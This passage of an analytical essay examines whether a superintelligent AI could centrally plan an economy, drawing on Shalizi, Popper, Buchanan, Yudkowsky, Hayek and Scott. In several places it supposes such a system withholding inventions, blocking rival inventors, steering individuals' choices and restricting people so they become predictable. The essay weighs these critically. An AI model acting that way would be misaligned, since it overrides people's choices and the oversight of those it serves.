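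Better mathematics could also help. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song proved that the time need only grow roughly as n^2.37, which would cut Shalizi's thousand years to about five months. The result is still theoretical because it relies on ways of multiplying large tables of numbers that are too cumbersome for real computers.

The estimate could also be far too low. If the plan had to specify dates as well as places, the problem might be a million times larger than the one with 12 million products. Under Shalizi's formula, even the perfectly shared supercomputer would then need about 3 million years to solve it. Many activities also have fixed costs, which linear programming can't handle. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, for example, needs a crew and fuel whether it carries one passenger or a hundred. No general method solves large problems with fixed costs efficiently.

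Others have claimed that planning is much easier than this. The computer scientist Paul Cockshott's *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* (1990) cites a Soviet economist's estimate that the world's whole population would need millions of years to solve the equations for Ukraine's plan, but offers a fast method. Shalizi replies that this method only adds up the inputs needed once someone has chosen the list of goods and the production techniques, and that those choices are the hard part.

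All these figures are for finding a nearly optimal plan. Real markets don't find one either, partly because fixed costs cause trouble for them too. A planner trying only to beat the existing economy could start from current production and look for improvements, such as a better timetable for freight trains. Shalizi says that the difficulties are "about scale, not principle", and that his argument doesn't apply to central banks or to other attempts to steer a market.

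### Discoveries nobody has made yet

A planner in 1900 could not have allowed for antibiotics or the transistor. The philosopher Karl Popper generalized this point in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what they will discover later, because anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, and said that this limit applies to calculating machines as well as to scientists.

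A planner might not need to know every detail of a future discovery. Someone could reasonably have predicted in 1990 that computers would be much faster by 2000 without knowing how to build them. Popper's argument is stronger against plans that depend on details, such as which industries a new technology will destroy.

Popper's argument doesn't rule out a superintelligence predicting what human scientists will discover, because the system could make the same discoveries first. If it were decades ahead of them, their discoveries would rarely surprise it. It could also hold back its own inventions until it had worked out their likely effects on society, and then choose when to release them.

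A superintelligent system would still be unable to foresee its own next discoveries, because some would depend on experiments whose results it couldn't know in advance. Commenting on Amodei's essay, Arena Magazine's *Life Liberty and Superintelligence* says there is no reason to assume that a powerful AI would simply "know" the recipe for a room-temperature superconductor rather than have to search for one. Amodei thinks that with many more talented researchers, the most important discoveries in biology could come at least ten times as fast. Faster discoveries would make any plan based on current knowledge go out of date sooner.

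The planner could release inventions slowly to prevent surprises. It would also have to stop everyone else, including any rival AI, from inventing things. That would make the future easier to plan, but people would go without cures and comforts they would otherwise have had.

### Wants that don't exist yet

The workshop's planner valued a coat at 8 points and a blanket at 4. A planner of a whole economy would need such a number for each of billions of goods, and nobody has preferences that detailed. Shalizi thinks planners would have to make up most of the numbers. Voters could choose between summaries of different plans, but officials would still have to fill in the details, which would mean choosing between people's interests.

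A superintelligence could learn many existing preferences by asking people or watching what they buy. But in 1982 the economist James Buchanan argued that people in a market don't start with a complete set of preferences, and find out what they will choose only by taking part. If he is right, even an all-knowing planner couldn't look up those choices beforehand, because the preferences behind them wouldn't exist yet.

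One reply to Buchanan is that meteorologists forecast tomorrow's weather even though it doesn't exist yet. Similarly, a superintelligence might predict whether Maria will choose to become a doctor or a musician, even if she has no preference today. This objection is fair if her choice follows from facts that already exist.

But the planner might not be able to tell from a prediction what would be good for Maria. Suppose she would become a contented doctor if she spent the summer with her aunt, and a contented musician if she went to band camp. Even if the planner knew both facts perfectly, neither would show what Maria "really" wants, and the planner would be making the choice for her by arranging her summer.

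Yudkowsky's proposal has the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders about an abstract mathematical game. Their concerns depend heavily on what they have learned, so what humanity "would want" may depend on what the system teaches its simulated people, and in what order.

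Yudkowsky saw part of this problem. He calls it "spread" when a person's future wishes are unpredictable and "muddle" when they contradict each other, as when someone would want a banana only if he didn't have one. Where humanity's future depends on decisions people haven't made yet, he wants the system to leave options open and wait. If people's wishes are too chaotic, it should call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. These precautions are sensible, but they leave much of the future unplanned.

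### Setting the rules

A country can make everyone drive on the left without knowing where anyone is going. Hayek had this kind of rule in mind when he distinguished predicting a general pattern from predicting individual events in *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964). An economist may be able to predict queues when the state holds the price of bread too low, without being able to say who will stand in them. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek said that policymakers should act like gardeners, who provide good conditions for growth, rather than craftsmen, who shape every detail.

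A superintelligence could be extremely good at shaping the conditions in which a society grows, as a gardener does for plants. Amodei notes that the planners behind East Asia's rapid growth used a few policies, such as support for exporters, rather than controlling whole economies. He also cites the top-down campaign that eliminated smallpox in the 1970s. Health workers could find new cases and vaccinate the people around them, so the campaign didn't need to predict years ahead who would catch the disease. Nearly everyone also agreed on the goal.

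Choosing rules still requires some forecasting. A city considering a rent cap needs to know whether landlords would stop building, and data from before the cap may not show how they would respond. The city can try the cap in one district first. A superintelligence could run more trials and learn more from each, but some rules, such as a law that changes how children grow up, are hard to test on a small scale or to undo.

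Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligent system should need less agreement to prevent something people would predictably regret than to push humanity towards one particular future. This would also reduce how much the system has to know. For example, it could use an understanding of fire to keep a city from burning down without knowing how anyone there would like to live.

### Making people easier to predict

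A powerful planner could also make people easier to predict by changing them or limiting what they can do. A prison guard can predict where an inmate will be at three in the morning much better than the inmate's mother could before his arrest. The guard doesn't need to understand him any better than she did, because the inmate is locked in a cell.

*Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James Scott, describes how governments have made whole societies "legible", meaning that officials can easily count, tax and direct the people in them. States gave people permanent surnames, standardised weights and measures, and redrew villages to make them simple to map. German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single kind of tree, which made the timber yield easy to calculate. The first crop grew well, but later ones suffered, partly because the foresters had removed much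 of what kept the soil healthy.

Information theory shows why this works. If a person has 1,024 equally likely ways to spend an evening, a planner needs 10 bits to know which one she will choose. If a curfew leaves her only 4, the planner needs at most 2. By Ashby's law, a controller needs enough responses to match the disturbances it faces. A planner with few responses can get the same result by allowing fewer disturbances.

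Keeping people under control takes much less knowledge than planning what is good for them. Suppose a town has 1,000 residents and 32 kinds of job, each equally likely to suit any given resident. To give everyone the right job, the planner needs 5 bits of information about each person, or 5,000 bits in total. It can stop everyone from leaving by guarding the roads, without knowing what any of them would enjoy. The hidden knowledge that Sunstein and Hayek describe is therefore a serious obstacle to a planner trying to help people flourish, but it offers much less protection against one trying only to make them obey.

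Amodei worries that AI will enable much better surveillance and propaganda, which he calls major tools of autocrats. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power", and that it is unclear whether our institutions are mature enough to use it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also warn that centralised economic power can lead to centralised political power.

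Repressive governments also need information about their people, but frightened people hide what they think. This is one reason the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell so unexpectedly in 1989. Amodei points out that such governments survive partly by keeping people from realising how many others share their anger, and he hopes AI will help dissidents find one another. But a government with better AI might read private messages well enough to find the dissidents first. If it could detect their first meeting and arrest everyone there, it wouldn't have to predict a revolt months ahead.

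Restricting people's choices also makes it harder to find out what would be good for them. A choice among 1,024 things can reveal up to 10 bits of information about what someone likes, while a choice among 4 can reveal at most 2 bits. If the shops sell only one kind of shoe, the planner can predict which kind people will buy, but can't learn from the sales figures which kind they would have preferred.
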